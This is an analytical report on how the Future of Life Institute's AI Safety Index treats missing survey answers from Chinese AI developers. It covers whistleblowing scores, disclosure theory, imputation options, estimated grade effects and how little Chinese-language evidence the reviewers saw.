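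Z.ai's ambitions do not seem to have stood in the way either. According to Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026), investors have favored the company because of its focus on AI that rivals human intelligence, and it has said it will not pursue short-term income from applications. This doesn't strictly contradict the statement, which is about superintelligence and not human-level AI, but the two goals are somewhat in tension.

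Foreign reputation matters more to some companies than to others. Z.ai is less well known abroad than DeepSeek, whose R1 model made it famous, or Alibaba, one of the world's largest e-commerce companies, so it may gain more from appearing in an international report as the Chinese developer that cooperates. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, where foreign investors can buy them, and it may want to show that it takes its safety commitments from the Seoul summit seriously.

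Investors cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. If companies answered mainly to satisfy foreign shareholders, Alibaba Cloud should have been the first of the three to answer. The explanation fits DeepSeek better, which has no public shareholders to reassure.

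## How is a missing answer scored?

The Future of Life Institute has no single rule for missing answers. A company's silence can affect its grades in three ways:

- For whistleblowing policies, the institute's staff do the scoring themselves, and they give zero points wherever they have no information.
- One of the 37 indicators records whether the company answered the survey at all.
- For most other indicators, the grading sheets have an entry such as "No public-facing whistleblower policy found," and each reviewer decides how much it should count against the company.

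### The zero rule

The staff rate each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. One item is whether the company confirms in writing within seven days that it has received a report. Most items come from international references such as the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the staff added some about AI. The resulting table is one of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability.

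The staff work from public documents and survey answers. If neither covers an item, the company gets 0 points for it. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 grading sheets both include the sentence "Where no information was available, 0 points were assigned."

The items fall into five groups: reporting channels (8 items), protection from retaliation (7), investigations (5), oversight of the system (5) and AI safety (4). The institute does not explain how it combines them. But averaging the items within each group, and then averaging the five groups, reproduces most of the printed scores:

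$$Q = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{i=1}^{m_k} s_{ik}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the company's score on item $i$ of group $k$, and $m_k$ is the number of items in that group. Alibaba Cloud, for example, averages 1.63 for reporting channels, 0.29 for protection from retaliation, 0.40 for investigations, and 0 for the other two groups. The mean of the five is 0.46, which the institute prints as 0.5.

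| Company | Evidence the staff scored in Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Survey answers | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Published policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Harassment policy and survey answers | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Survey answers from Winter 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group's code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
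| Mistral | A short public statement | not in the Index | 0.5 |
| Z.ai | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Three of the Summer 2026 figures do not match the item scores printed below them. By the formula, Google DeepMind should have 5.8, xAI 1.2 and Mistral 0.1. The figures for the Chinese companies are correct.)

A company can score well on this indicator without publishing its policy. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers earned it a higher score than OpenAI, which publishes its policy in full. Answering the survey probably helps a company more here than on any other indicator.

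When xAI did not return the survey in 2026, the staff scored its Winter 2025 answers again. The institute does not say when it reuses old answers or for how long. Reusing them means a company that has answered before loses less by not responding.

Z.ai has returned every survey, but it had no earlier whistleblowing answers to reuse. In its Summer 2025 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI and xAI with answering all 16 whistleblowing questions. Z.ai's entry read "No transparency" and did not mention its survey, so the company probably gave no useful answers on the subject. It skipped the whistleblowing questions in the next two surveys and got 0.0 both times, the same score as DeepSeek.

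### What a zero can hide

A zero in this table can mean either that the staff read a policy and found a feature missing or that they had nothing to read.

This affects the leading companies too. All nine companies score zero on five of the items, including rules on how long to keep investigation records. Given its size, Google probably has such rules that nobody outside the company has seen.

The code of ethics that the staff scored for Alibaba Cloud refers to separate whistleblower rules and procedures, which the staff did not see and which Alibaba updates from time to time. The staff's link leads to a copy of the code that Alibaba filed with the US securities regulator in 2014. Alibaba Cloud has zeros on 23 of the 29 items, and some of those features may well be in the separate rules.

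Meta was in a similar position in Winter 2025. Its code of conduct mentioned a whistleblower policy that outsiders could not find, and Meta scored 2.2. After Meta answered the survey, its score rose to 4.7. Part of the rise may reflect new rules, because Meta was also working on a procedure for reporting AI risks. But its score for the range of people covered rose from 2 to 10, which looks more like the result of a gap in the earlier evidence.

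Scores can also change when the evidence has not. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that its whistleblowing arrangements had not changed, yet 11 of its 29 item scores changed and its average rose by 0.7. For xAI, the staff changed six item scores, although the table lists only the old survey as their source. They may have read the same answers differently the second time. A difference of half a point between two companies therefore means little, including the gap between Alibaba Cloud and the two companies at 0.0.

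### An indicator for taking part

The Information Sharing domain has an indicator called FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement. Each company's entry is either a link to its survey answers or a note such as "None Received." The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) links to Z.ai's answers. DeepSeek's entry in Summer 2026 was "None Received."

The staff know who returned the form, so this indicator involves no guesswork. Answering a safety survey in public is a kind of information sharing, so the indicator belongs in that domain. But it measures cooperation with one organisation, and a company could be open with its regulator and its customers and still get "None Received."

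The indicator also means that one unreturned questionnaire can count against a company in more than one place. DeepSeek's missing answers contributed to its 0.0 for whistleblowing, in Governance & Accountability, and to a bad mark in Information Sharing. Z.ai left the whistleblowing part blank but avoided the bad mark by returning the form. The institute's scorecard also has a row beneath the grades showing who responded.

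On another indicator, the staff softened an absence with a few words of context. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, runs a voluntary scheme in which AI developers report on their safety practices. The entry for the three Chinese companies is "No Submission (Not based in G7 nation)," while the entry for Mistral, which is French, is only "No Submission." The survey entries for the Chinese companies have no such note.

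### How reviewers read an empty entry

Most indicators have neither a points system nor a yes-or-no answer. The reviewers get a short entry and must decide what it is worth. In Governance & Accountability, DeepSeek's entries for Summer 2026 amount to this:

- It is a for-profit company.
- The staff found no public whistleblowing policy.
- Its policy scored 0.0 for quality.
- The staff found no public or media record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements, or leaks.

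Reviewers disagreed most clearly about the last entry, for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral alike. Some found "not much to evaluate," while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

The institute's guidance supports both readings. Its notes on good practice for this indicator list "no credible retaliation cases in the last 24 months," and DeepSeek meets that condition. But they also include signs of a healthy culture, such as leaders who praise internal critics, or an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. DeepSeek has published no evidence of this sort.

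The absence of reported retaliation is weak evidence. An employee who wants to complain publicly needs a journalist or a court willing to take up the case, and the institute tells reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. The lack of reports could therefore mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak.

The letter scale has no grade for insufficient evidence. In Governance & Accountability, a D stands for "weak governance" and an F for "no credible accountability framework." A reviewer who doesn't know how a company is governed must still choose a letter that describes its governance, or perhaps leave the company out.

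DeepSeek's grades show how much this choice matters. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers the same four facts about DeepSeek, including the 0.0, and the company scored 1.14 for the domain. No letter is worth 1.14, so the reviewers cannot all have given the same grade. In Summer 2026, the evidence was the same, but DeepSeek got an F, which means its score fell below 0.7, a drop of more than 0.44. The panel had changed slightly, and some of the remaining reviewers may have become stricter.

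Alibaba Cloud got a D- in the same domain, the highest grade of the three, although it is the only one with a documented case of retaliation. In 2021, Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The reviewers noted that the company's record did not match its policy. But Alibaba Cloud had a policy they could read, and that seems to have counted for more than the lack of documented retaliation at Z.ai and DeepSeek.

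### The case for scoring silence as zero

Economists have a good argument for scoring an unknown policy as if it did not exist. Suppose five companies have whistleblowing policies that deserve 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and reviewers give each silent company the average for the silent group. If no company answers, they all get 6, so the companies with 8 and 10 do better by answering. The average of the other three is 4, so the company with 6 answers too. The average of the last two is 3, so the company with 4 also answers. Only the worst company stays silent, and the reviewers can infer its score from that.

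Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), developed the argument for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. If sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, buyers should assume the worst about anything left out, and sellers who expect this have a reason to disclose.

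If the argument holds for the Index, a company that says nothing about its whistleblowing policy probably has a very poor one or none, and zero is a fair estimate. The argument depends on four conditions:

- Answering costs the company little.
- The raters can check the answer.
- The raters know that the company saw the question.
- The company cares about its score.

### Does the argument hold for Chinese developers?

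Answering the questionnaire takes some staff time, which DeepSeek and Alibaba can easily spare. The political risk may be a bigger concern. If Beijing's reported instruction that DeepSeek should not talk to the media without approval also covers surveys, answering could harm DeepSeek even if its policy is good.

A simple model shows how this changes the fair score. Suppose that policy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the burden of answering is equivalent to losing $c$ points. If every company below $t$ stays silent, the silent group averages $t/2$. A company at exactly $t$ is indifferent between answering and staying silent, so $t - c = t/2$, which gives $t = 2c$. If $c = 2$, every company below 4 stays silent, and the fair score for silence is 2, not 0.

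Some of the items could be risky for any Chinese company to meet, such as protection for employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. The examples in Winter 2025 were the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the Summer 2026 wording has no examples. A Beijing company that promised to protect staff who report to a US government agency would gain points in the Index but might well get into trouble at home.

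The staff mostly have to take companies at their word, although they can catch some false statements about public documents. When Z.ai claimed in Winter 2025 to have published a safety framework, the staff noted that they could find none online. But they can't check an answer about an internal whistleblowing procedure unless the company supplies the document. A company with a poor policy could therefore claim a good one, and a company that doesn't answer might just be more honest than one that does.

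Z.ai returned the survey, so it had certainly seen the whistleblowing section. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had probably seen it too.

Even a modest doubt matters. Suppose that answering is free, but a share $p$ of companies never see the survey, whatever their policies are like. The silent group is then a mixture of companies that missed the survey, whose average is 5, and companies that saw it and chose not to answer because their policies were worse than the score for silence. The fair score for silence, $t$, is the average of this mixture:

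$$t = \frac{5p + (1-p)\,\frac{t}{10}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{p + (1-p)\,\frac{t}{10}}$$

If one company in five misses the survey, $t$ is about 3.1. The real share is probably much lower for companies this well known, but the fair score is zero only if that share is zero.

A company with good news has a reason to share it only if the Index affects its business. Z.ai seems to care about its score, given its record of answering. DeepSeek's users probably choose it for price and performance. If its managers pay no attention to the Index, the company's silence is not evidence about its policies.

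The argument has also failed for US companies. It implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which did not answer in Summer 2025, had some of the worst whistleblowing policies. When both answered the next survey, they scored 4.7 and 4.9, about as high as any company in that edition. It seems unlikely, at least for Google, that they wrote their policies in the few months between surveys.

The argument therefore works best for Z.ai, which saw the questions, answered others that were at least as sensitive, and left out the whistleblowing part in two consecutive editions. It did not choose the survey's option to report having no policy, but a company with a good policy would have had every reason to describe it, so zero is probably close to the truth. DeepSeek answered nothing, so its silence on one subject is much weaker evidence. A low score may still be right, because few companies have whistleblowing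 policies that cover AI safety, but that is a guess based on companies in general. For Alibaba Cloud, a zero on every item that the code of ethics does not cover is probably too harsh.

### A zero as a penalty

A teacher who gives a zero for missing homework is trying to get the next piece handed in, not estimating how well the pupil would have done. The institute could defend its rule for missing answers in the same way, since it wants companies to disclose more. Answering more than doubled Meta's whistleblowing score.

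The pressure to answer has not worked on DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The rule also gives companies no reason to admit a weakness. A company that reports having no policy gets 0.0, the same as one that prefers not to answer, but it has also made the weakness public. If the institute wants honest answers, it should give at least a little credit to companies that admit they have no policy.

The bigger problem is that the 0.0 looks like a measurement of quality rather than a penalty, because it appears in the same row as Anthropic's 5.7 under the heading "Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis." A 0.0 would be right on the neighbouring indicator, Whistleblowing Policy Transparency, because a company that publishes nothing has no transparency. Quality needs different treatment, since a secret policy can still be a good one.

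### Alternatives to a zero

How statisticians handle missing answers depends mostly on why they are missing. If companies missed the survey by accident, those that answered are a fair guide to those that didn't. If companies stay silent because their practices are poor, the answers received make the whole group look better than it is. The institute cannot tell which applies to DeepSeek, so any method risks giving the company the wrong score.

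A grader could **leave the indicator out** and grade the company on the rest. DeepSeek's Governance & Accountability grade would then depend mainly on its being a for-profit company with no reported scandals. This method rewards companies for saying nothing. xAI described its policy in some detail in Winter 2025 and scored 1.0 for it, so it might have received a better grade here by not describing the policy at all.

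A grader could fill the gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. The usual estimate is the average for similar companies, and here the result depends almost entirely on which companies count as similar. The five companies that have published a full policy or described one in the survey average 4.5, so DeepSeek would get 4.5 for a policy that no outsider has seen. If only Chinese companies count, the only figure is Alibaba Cloud's 0.5, which is too low if the staff missed its internal rules. Reusing a company's old answers, as the staff did for xAI, is also imputation. This is sensible for a year or so, but the answers go out of date, and a company that has never answered has none to reuse.

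The institute could **mark the company as ungraded**. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) does something similar in its own ratings, which cover only how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, not how good those systems are. The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that unpublished policies make "neutral assessment impossible." But a company with a terrible policy could then avoid a bad grade by hiding it. The institute would also have a harder time ranking companies, and the rankings are much of the reason newspapers cover the Index.

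The institute could **report a range**, from the score a company would get if every unknown item were a 0 to the score it would get if every unknown item were a 10. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, the range would be 0 to 10. For Alibaba Cloud, it would be about 0.5 to 8.8 if all 23 of its zeros reflect missing information. No company has scored above 5.7, so the institute could reasonably lower the upper limits, but the ranges would still overlap too much to rank the three companies. A range is the most accurate picture of what the staff know, but the least useful to a reader who wants to compare companies.

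A range shows how much a company could gain or lose by answering, which a single score can't. If the institute wants to keep single scores, it could at least print a dash where its staff had no information and a zero where they had read a policy and found the feature missing. DeepSeek and Z.ai would each have 29 dashes, and reviewers could decide how to score them.

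## How much of the low grades could non-response explain?

Non-response probably accounts for at most about 0.4 of a point on a scale that runs to 4.3. Adding 0.4 would raise DeepSeek from an F to a D- and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to a D, still far behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and gives only letter grades for the domains in Summer 2026, but the published numbers do set some limits.

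### What one domain is worth

One full grade point in one domain adds 1/6, or 0.17, to the overall score. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, which is 1.14 below Google DeepMind's 2.01, so Alibaba Cloud would need 1.14 × 6 = 6.8 more grade points to catch up, an average of more than a full grade per domain.

| Company and target | Gap in overall score | Grade points needed across the six domains |
|---|---|---|
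| DeepSeek, to reach a D- (0.70) | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek, to match Z.ai (0.88) | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud, to match Meta (1.32) | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud, to match Google DeepMind (2.01) | 1.14 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek, to match Google DeepMind (2.01) | 1.54 | 9.2 |

Non-response most directly affects the indicator for taking part in the survey, one of ten in Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, which the institute does not require, going from an F to an A+ on this indicator would add 4.3/10 = 0.43 to the domain score and 0.43/6 = 0.07 to the overall score. DeepSeek's overall score would rise to 0.54 and Alibaba Cloud's to 0.94, so neither company's overall letter would change. Alibaba Cloud would move ahead of Z.ai, but only because the two are almost tied.

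### What the letters hide

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition gives a letter grade for every domain. Converting these grades to numbers and averaging them gives lower scores than the published ones, so they are not a reliable way to estimate the survey's effect.

| Company | Average of the letter values | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 |
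| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Alibaba Cloud is 0.12 ahead of Z.ai when scored from the letter grades, but 0.01 behind in the published scores. Converting scores to letters rounds them down, and an F covers everything below 0.7, so companies with several Fs lose the most.

So a company's answers can raise its score without changing its letter grade. In Existential Safety, the grading sheet has almost nothing on DeepSeek's and Alibaba Cloud's safeguards for internal use of their models. For Z.ai, it lists several safeguards from the survey, including live monitoring of suspicious outputs. All three companies got an F. Z.ai's answers may have added anywhere from nothing to 0.7 to its domain score, which would be up to 0.12 overall.

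### Companies that answered and companies that did not

In Summer 2026 the five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 and the four that did not averaged 0.58. The two earlier editions give very different results, so this gap of 1.25 is weaker evidence that non-response lowers grades than it first appears.

| Edition | Average of companies that answered | Average of companies that did not | Gap |
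|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 1.32 | 1.46 | −0.14 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.87 | 1.03 | +0.84 |
| Summer 2026 | 1.83 | 0.58 | +1.25 |

In Summer 2025, companies that did not answer the survey scored higher than those that did, because the non-respondents included Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The gap between the two groups mostly reflects which companies are in each, rather than an effect of answering. By 2026, all of the strongest companies had started answering.

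Comparing Chinese companies with each other removes some of this problem. Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud did not, but their overall scores differ by only 0.01. They got the same letter grade in five domains. Z.ai did worse in the sixth, Governance & Accountability, having skipped the whistleblowing questions.

Across the three editions, Z.ai can be compared five times with a Chinese company that did not answer the survey, and it scored higher every time. Its lead ranged from 0.01 to 0.41 and averaged 0.18, equivalent to about one grade point in one domain. Not all of that lead comes from the survey, since Z.ai also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

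The two Chinese companies that did not answer the survey averaged 0.67 in Summer 2026, compared with 0.49 for xAI and Mistral, the two Western non-respondents. With two companies in each group this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that reviewers mark Chinese companies down more than Western ones for not responding.

### Companies that changed their minds

Four companies have started or stopped answering since Summer 2025, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

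| Company | Editions compared | Survey | Change in score | Average change of companies that neither started nor stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summer to Winter 2025 | Started answering | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| Google DeepMind | Summer to Winter 2025 | Started answering | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Meta | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Started answering | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| xAI | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Stopped answering | −0.52 | −0.17 |

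Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which started answering the survey, gained 0.18 on average, less than the five companies whose response behaviour did not change. But most of the gain among those five came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, for which reviewers had a summary of Chinese regulation for the first time. The other three gained only 0.06 on average, 0.11 less than Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The estimated effect of answering the survey is therefore negative or positive depending on which companies are used for comparison.

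The domain grades are no clearer. Google DeepMind rose from a D to a C- in Governance & Accountability, as one would expect from a company that had just described its whistleblowing policy. That rise adds between 0.07 and 0.17 to its overall score. But OpenAI, which answered the survey both times, rose from a C- to a C+ in the same domain, and Anthropic fell from an A- to a B- after it started answering. The institute also moved its lobbying indicator out of this domain between the two editions, so the grades are not quite comparable.

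Google DeepMind's other large gain was in Safety Frameworks, where its grade rose from a D+ to a C+. Some of the gain may come from a change of graders, because SaferAI graded that domain for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition.

Meta and xAI fit the theory better, since Meta's score rose after it answered the survey and xAI's fell after it stopped answering. However, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 in the same period, slightly more than xAI's, without any change in its behaviour.

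The staff also rescored xAI's old whistleblowing answers and gave the policy the same 1.0, so missing whistleblowing answers can't explain why xAI's Governance & Accountability grade dropped from a D to an F. Non-response may have hurt xAI elsewhere. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the survey has a question about safety teams. xAI also fell from a C to a D in Information Sharing, which lowers its overall score by between 0.12 and 0.22. The participation indicator may account for part of this drop.

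Meta changed a great deal besides its survey response. It published a second version of its safety framework and a long safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. Its whistleblowing score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 out of 10, which can be converted into a share of its overall gain if the four governance indicators count equally:

- The rise of 2.5 points is 25% of the scale, or 1.08 on the 4.3-point grade scale.
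- Whistleblowing quality is one of four indicators, so the domain score rises by 1.08/4 = 0.27.
- The domain is one of six, so the overall score rises by 0.27/6, or about 0.04.

Meta's overall gain was 0.22, so the survey's best-documented effect accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Meta's Current Harms grade fell from a D+ to a D-, although its overall result improved. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use to that domain, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over child safety.

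The change of reviewers could matter as much as any of this. If the two reviewers who left after Winter 2025 had graded every company one full grade higher than the other six did, their departure alone would have lowered every score by 2/8, or 0.25. Their grades are confidential, so there is no way to check.

The institute could measure the survey's effect directly by asking a few reviewers to grade a company from public evidence alone, then showing them the survey answers and letting them revise their grades. Z.ai would be a good subject because little of the evidence on its internal practices comes from outside the survey.

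### Which domains could answers move?

The survey bears most directly on eight of the 37 indicators:

- external testing before release, in Risk Assessment
- existential safety strategy and internal monitoring, in Existential Safety
- the transparency and quality of the whistleblowing policy, in Governance & Accountability
- survey participation, the Seoul commitments (where the sheets note the status of the company's safety framework) and incident reporting, in Information Sharing.

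The table gives two estimates of how much answers on these eight could add, both with equal weights within each domain. In the first, a company goes from nothing to an A+ on all eight. In the second, its answers earn the grade Google DeepMind got for the whole domain, such as a C- for governance.

| Domain | Indicators affected | Gain with an A+ on each | Gain with Google DeepMind's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
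| Risk Assessment | 1 of 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Existential Safety | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Information Sharing | 3 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Current Harms | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 8 of 37 | 1.05 | 0.42 |

Even an A+ on all eight indicators would not close Alibaba Cloud's gap of 1.14 to Google DeepMind. The second column is more realistic but still generous, because both companies that did not respond probably already have some credit on these indicators. In that scenario, DeepSeek would score 0.89, almost the same as Z.ai, and Alibaba Cloud would score 1.29, just below Meta.

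Reviewers can weight the indicators differently, so a harsher test is useful. Suppose Alibaba Cloud's answers raised its letter grades to Google DeepMind's in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. Google DeepMind's grades there are worth 2.3 + 1.7 + 2.7 = 6.7, and Alibaba Cloud's are worth 0 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. The difference of 5.0 would add 0.83 to Alibaba Cloud's score, or at most 0.89 allowing for the hidden decimals. Its score would then be at most 1.76, still below 2.01.

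Survey answers could help most in Governance & Accountability, because a company can get credit there for a policy it has never published. DeepSeek has the most to gain, while Alibaba Cloud already gets some credit for its code of ethics.

Risk Assessment grades would change less, because most of the domain's indicators depend on published test results. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, Z.ai, which told the institute that an outside body had tested its model, got a D+ in this domain, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got a D. Z.ai's lead over DeepSeek here was worth at most 0.12 in the overall score, and the outside test may not explain all of it.

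In Information Sharing, a company's good survey answer doesn't always appear on the grading sheet. The Future of Life Institute left Z.ai's answer about notifying a regulator out of the company's Summer 2026 entry on incident reporting. That entry has the same two paragraphs on Chinese law as DeepSeek's and Alibaba Cloud's. OpenAI's entry, by contrast, includes its answer to the same question. Reviewers received the full survey responses, so they could have found Z.ai's answer, but they would have had to look for it.

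In Existential Safety, the leading companies answered the survey at length and still got no better than a D+. A Chinese company with no published research on controlling advanced AI is unlikely to do better by responding, although a response could in theory raise this grade as much as the governance grade.

The **Safety Frameworks** grade depends on published documents, so a company without a framework can gain little by answering the survey. Reviewers did give Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams, even though Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. If DeepSeek has such a team, describing it might have raised its grade from F to D-, which would add at most 0.17 to its overall score.

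Responding to the survey would barely change grades in Current Harms, because benchmark results count for so much there. Of the low grades, DeepSeek's D- in this domain is the one non-response explains least.

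## What Chinese-language evidence reached the reviewers?

Very little Chinese-language evidence reached the reviewers. In the Summer 2026 grading sheets for Risk Assessment and Current Harms, which hold 15 of the 37 indicators, the institute's staff linked to 23 pages as evidence on Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Only two of those pages are in Chinese. Reviewers learned about Chinese rules mostly from the regulatory note, an English summary of Chinese law and standards that the staff wrote for them. On some indicators, reviewers got a description of the law instead of evidence about what the companies do.

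### Where the regulatory note came from

The Summer 2025 edition contained only a caution from the Future of Life Institute that China already regulated advanced AI, so its companies relied less on governing themselves, while the US and the UK had no such law. This helped explain the two Chinese companies' failing grades but did not change them.

The Future of Life Institute added the note in Winter 2025 because it wanted reviewers to judge Chinese companies in light of the rules they work under, and to set aside assumptions from the US and UK, where companies mostly govern themselves and publish documents about it. The Summer 2026 edition kept the note and added another reason for it, that some panelists might not know the recent Chinese legislation well.

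The Future of Life Institute leaves reviewers to judge how much credit a Chinese rule deserves. It says it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, which are common in the US, or to follow draft laws and standards that are not yet in force, which are common in China.

### The five levels of rules

The note opens with a two-page introduction that sorts Chinese rules into five levels. Each domain's grading sheet begins with a shorter summary.

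| Level | Examples | What it means for companies, according to the institute | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Personal Information Protection Law (2021); Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Shapes behavior most; requires filings, security assessments and content labels | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, removal from app stores, criminal liability |
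| Local law | Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations (2022) | Mostly promotes the industry; adds few prohibitions | Loss of subsidies, tax benefits or computing vouchers |
| Voluntary standards | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) | Not binding, but regulators use them to judge compliance with binding rules | No penalty of their own |
| Drafts | Shanghai draft standard on testing large models | No obligations; shows what may come and lets companies comment | None |
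| Policy guidance | National AI plan (2017); Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Steers companies toward state priorities before laws exist | Loss of official support; political friction |

Calling some of these standards "voluntary" is misleading. The 2023 Interim Measures require providers of many public AI services to assess their security, and the standard on basic security requirements sets out the method. A company could legally ignore the standard, but it would then have to convince a regulator that its own method was just as good.

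The note is a reasonable introduction for someone new to the subject, but it is hard to check. Its first two pages name more than twenty laws, standards and policies but contain only one link, to an English-language law article. They also list the 2023 Interim Measures twice under slightly different names.

The domain summaries show that Chinese law barely covers some of the Index's subjects. In Risk Assessment, the institute tells reviewers that no binding national rule or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, meaning the most serious dangers from the most capable models. The Shanghai draft comes closest. It lists abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, deceiving people and self-replication, but its required tests cover only cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but none of the three companies is based there.

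The Current Harms summary is more informative, describing binding rules on privacy and on labeling AI-generated content. The labeling rules affect what reviewers read about all three companies.

### Counting the links

The table counts the pages that the staff cited as evidence on each company in the Risk Assessment and Current Harms sheets, with Anthropic for comparison. Each page counts once per company, however often the staff cited it. The count leaves out benchmark sites, laws and other links used for several companies, as well as links to company home pages. Company papers include technical reports and system cards. Pages that a company posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, count as its own web pages.

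| Type of source | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers and reports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Company web pages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Chinese authorities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese-language press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English-language press | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **8** | **21** |
| Of which in Chinese | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

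Both Chinese-language pages concern Z.ai and privacy. One is the company's privacy policy, and the other is a notice on the messaging platform WeChat from a government body, the National Cyber Security Information Center, which found that Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot had collected more data than users had authorized.

English-language news articles make up 12 of the 23 pages on the Chinese companies. All 12 appear under the two indicators that the institute added in Summer 2026, on safety incidents and military use. They cover topics such as a DeepSeek database left open to the internet and US claims that Alibaba helps the Chinese military. The press coverage therefore gave reviewers information about these companies' problems and almost none about their safety work.

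On the 13 older indicators, the link counts are much closer, with two for DeepSeek, four for Z.ai, two for Alibaba Cloud and five for Anthropic. But the number of links is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. One of Anthropic's five is the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which the staff cite by page number in long entries on biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. In Risk Assessment, the DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud entries have no links and mostly read "Not Mentioned" or "No public mention."

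Some of the links are also out of date. The fine-tuning sheet lists DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as the models it covers, but its links lead to their predecessors, R1 and GLM-4.6. The regulatory summary for Risk Assessment also still refers to R1. The staff seem to have carried these passages over from an earlier edition.

The staff did use a few other Chinese pages, including the government database cited for DeepSeek's work on standards. For the Shanghai draft, they linked to a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The link contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses it supplies, so they may have found the page through ChatGPT. They cited the same site for a set of Chinese industry commitments that all three companies have signed.

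At least one piece of evidence is in the wrong company's entry. The Alibaba Cloud entry on safety incidents includes a survey answer listing five emergency measures, although Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey. The answer matches Z.ai's, which is missing from Z.ai's own entry on that indicator. The institute says it gave reviewers the full contents of the published sheets, so they probably saw the misplaced answer. At least some must have found the correct source in the survey responses, because the institute's summary credits Z.ai, not Alibaba Cloud, with the measures.

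### When a law stands in for evidence

On the watermarking indicator, the reviewers are supposed to consider whether a company marks AI-generated content in practice, how reliably others can detect the marks, and whether the detection tools are public. The staff describe what they found at each US company and at Mistral. Google has a working system called SynthID, for example, while the entry for Anthropic is "None found."

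DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share a single entry, which reads "Yes," followed by a summary of the national labeling standard and a statement that the government has acted against companies that broke the rules. The staff do not name those companies, link to a source, or describe a label used by any of the three developers.

The "Yes" is also more generous than the staff's treatment of OpenAI. They recorded OpenAI's image system as "No watermarking" because it relies on metadata, information attached to a file that anyone can strip out. The Chinese standard requires visible labels and metadata but makes a hidden mark in the content itself optional. A Chinese company could therefore comply by using a visible label and the same kind of metadata that the staff did not count as watermarking for OpenAI.

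The three companies probably label much of what their Chinese apps produce, since the rule is binding and regulators enforce it. But DeepSeek and Z.ai also release their model weights, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the labels off. The rules are aimed at services for the public in China, and there is nothing in the entry about users elsewhere.

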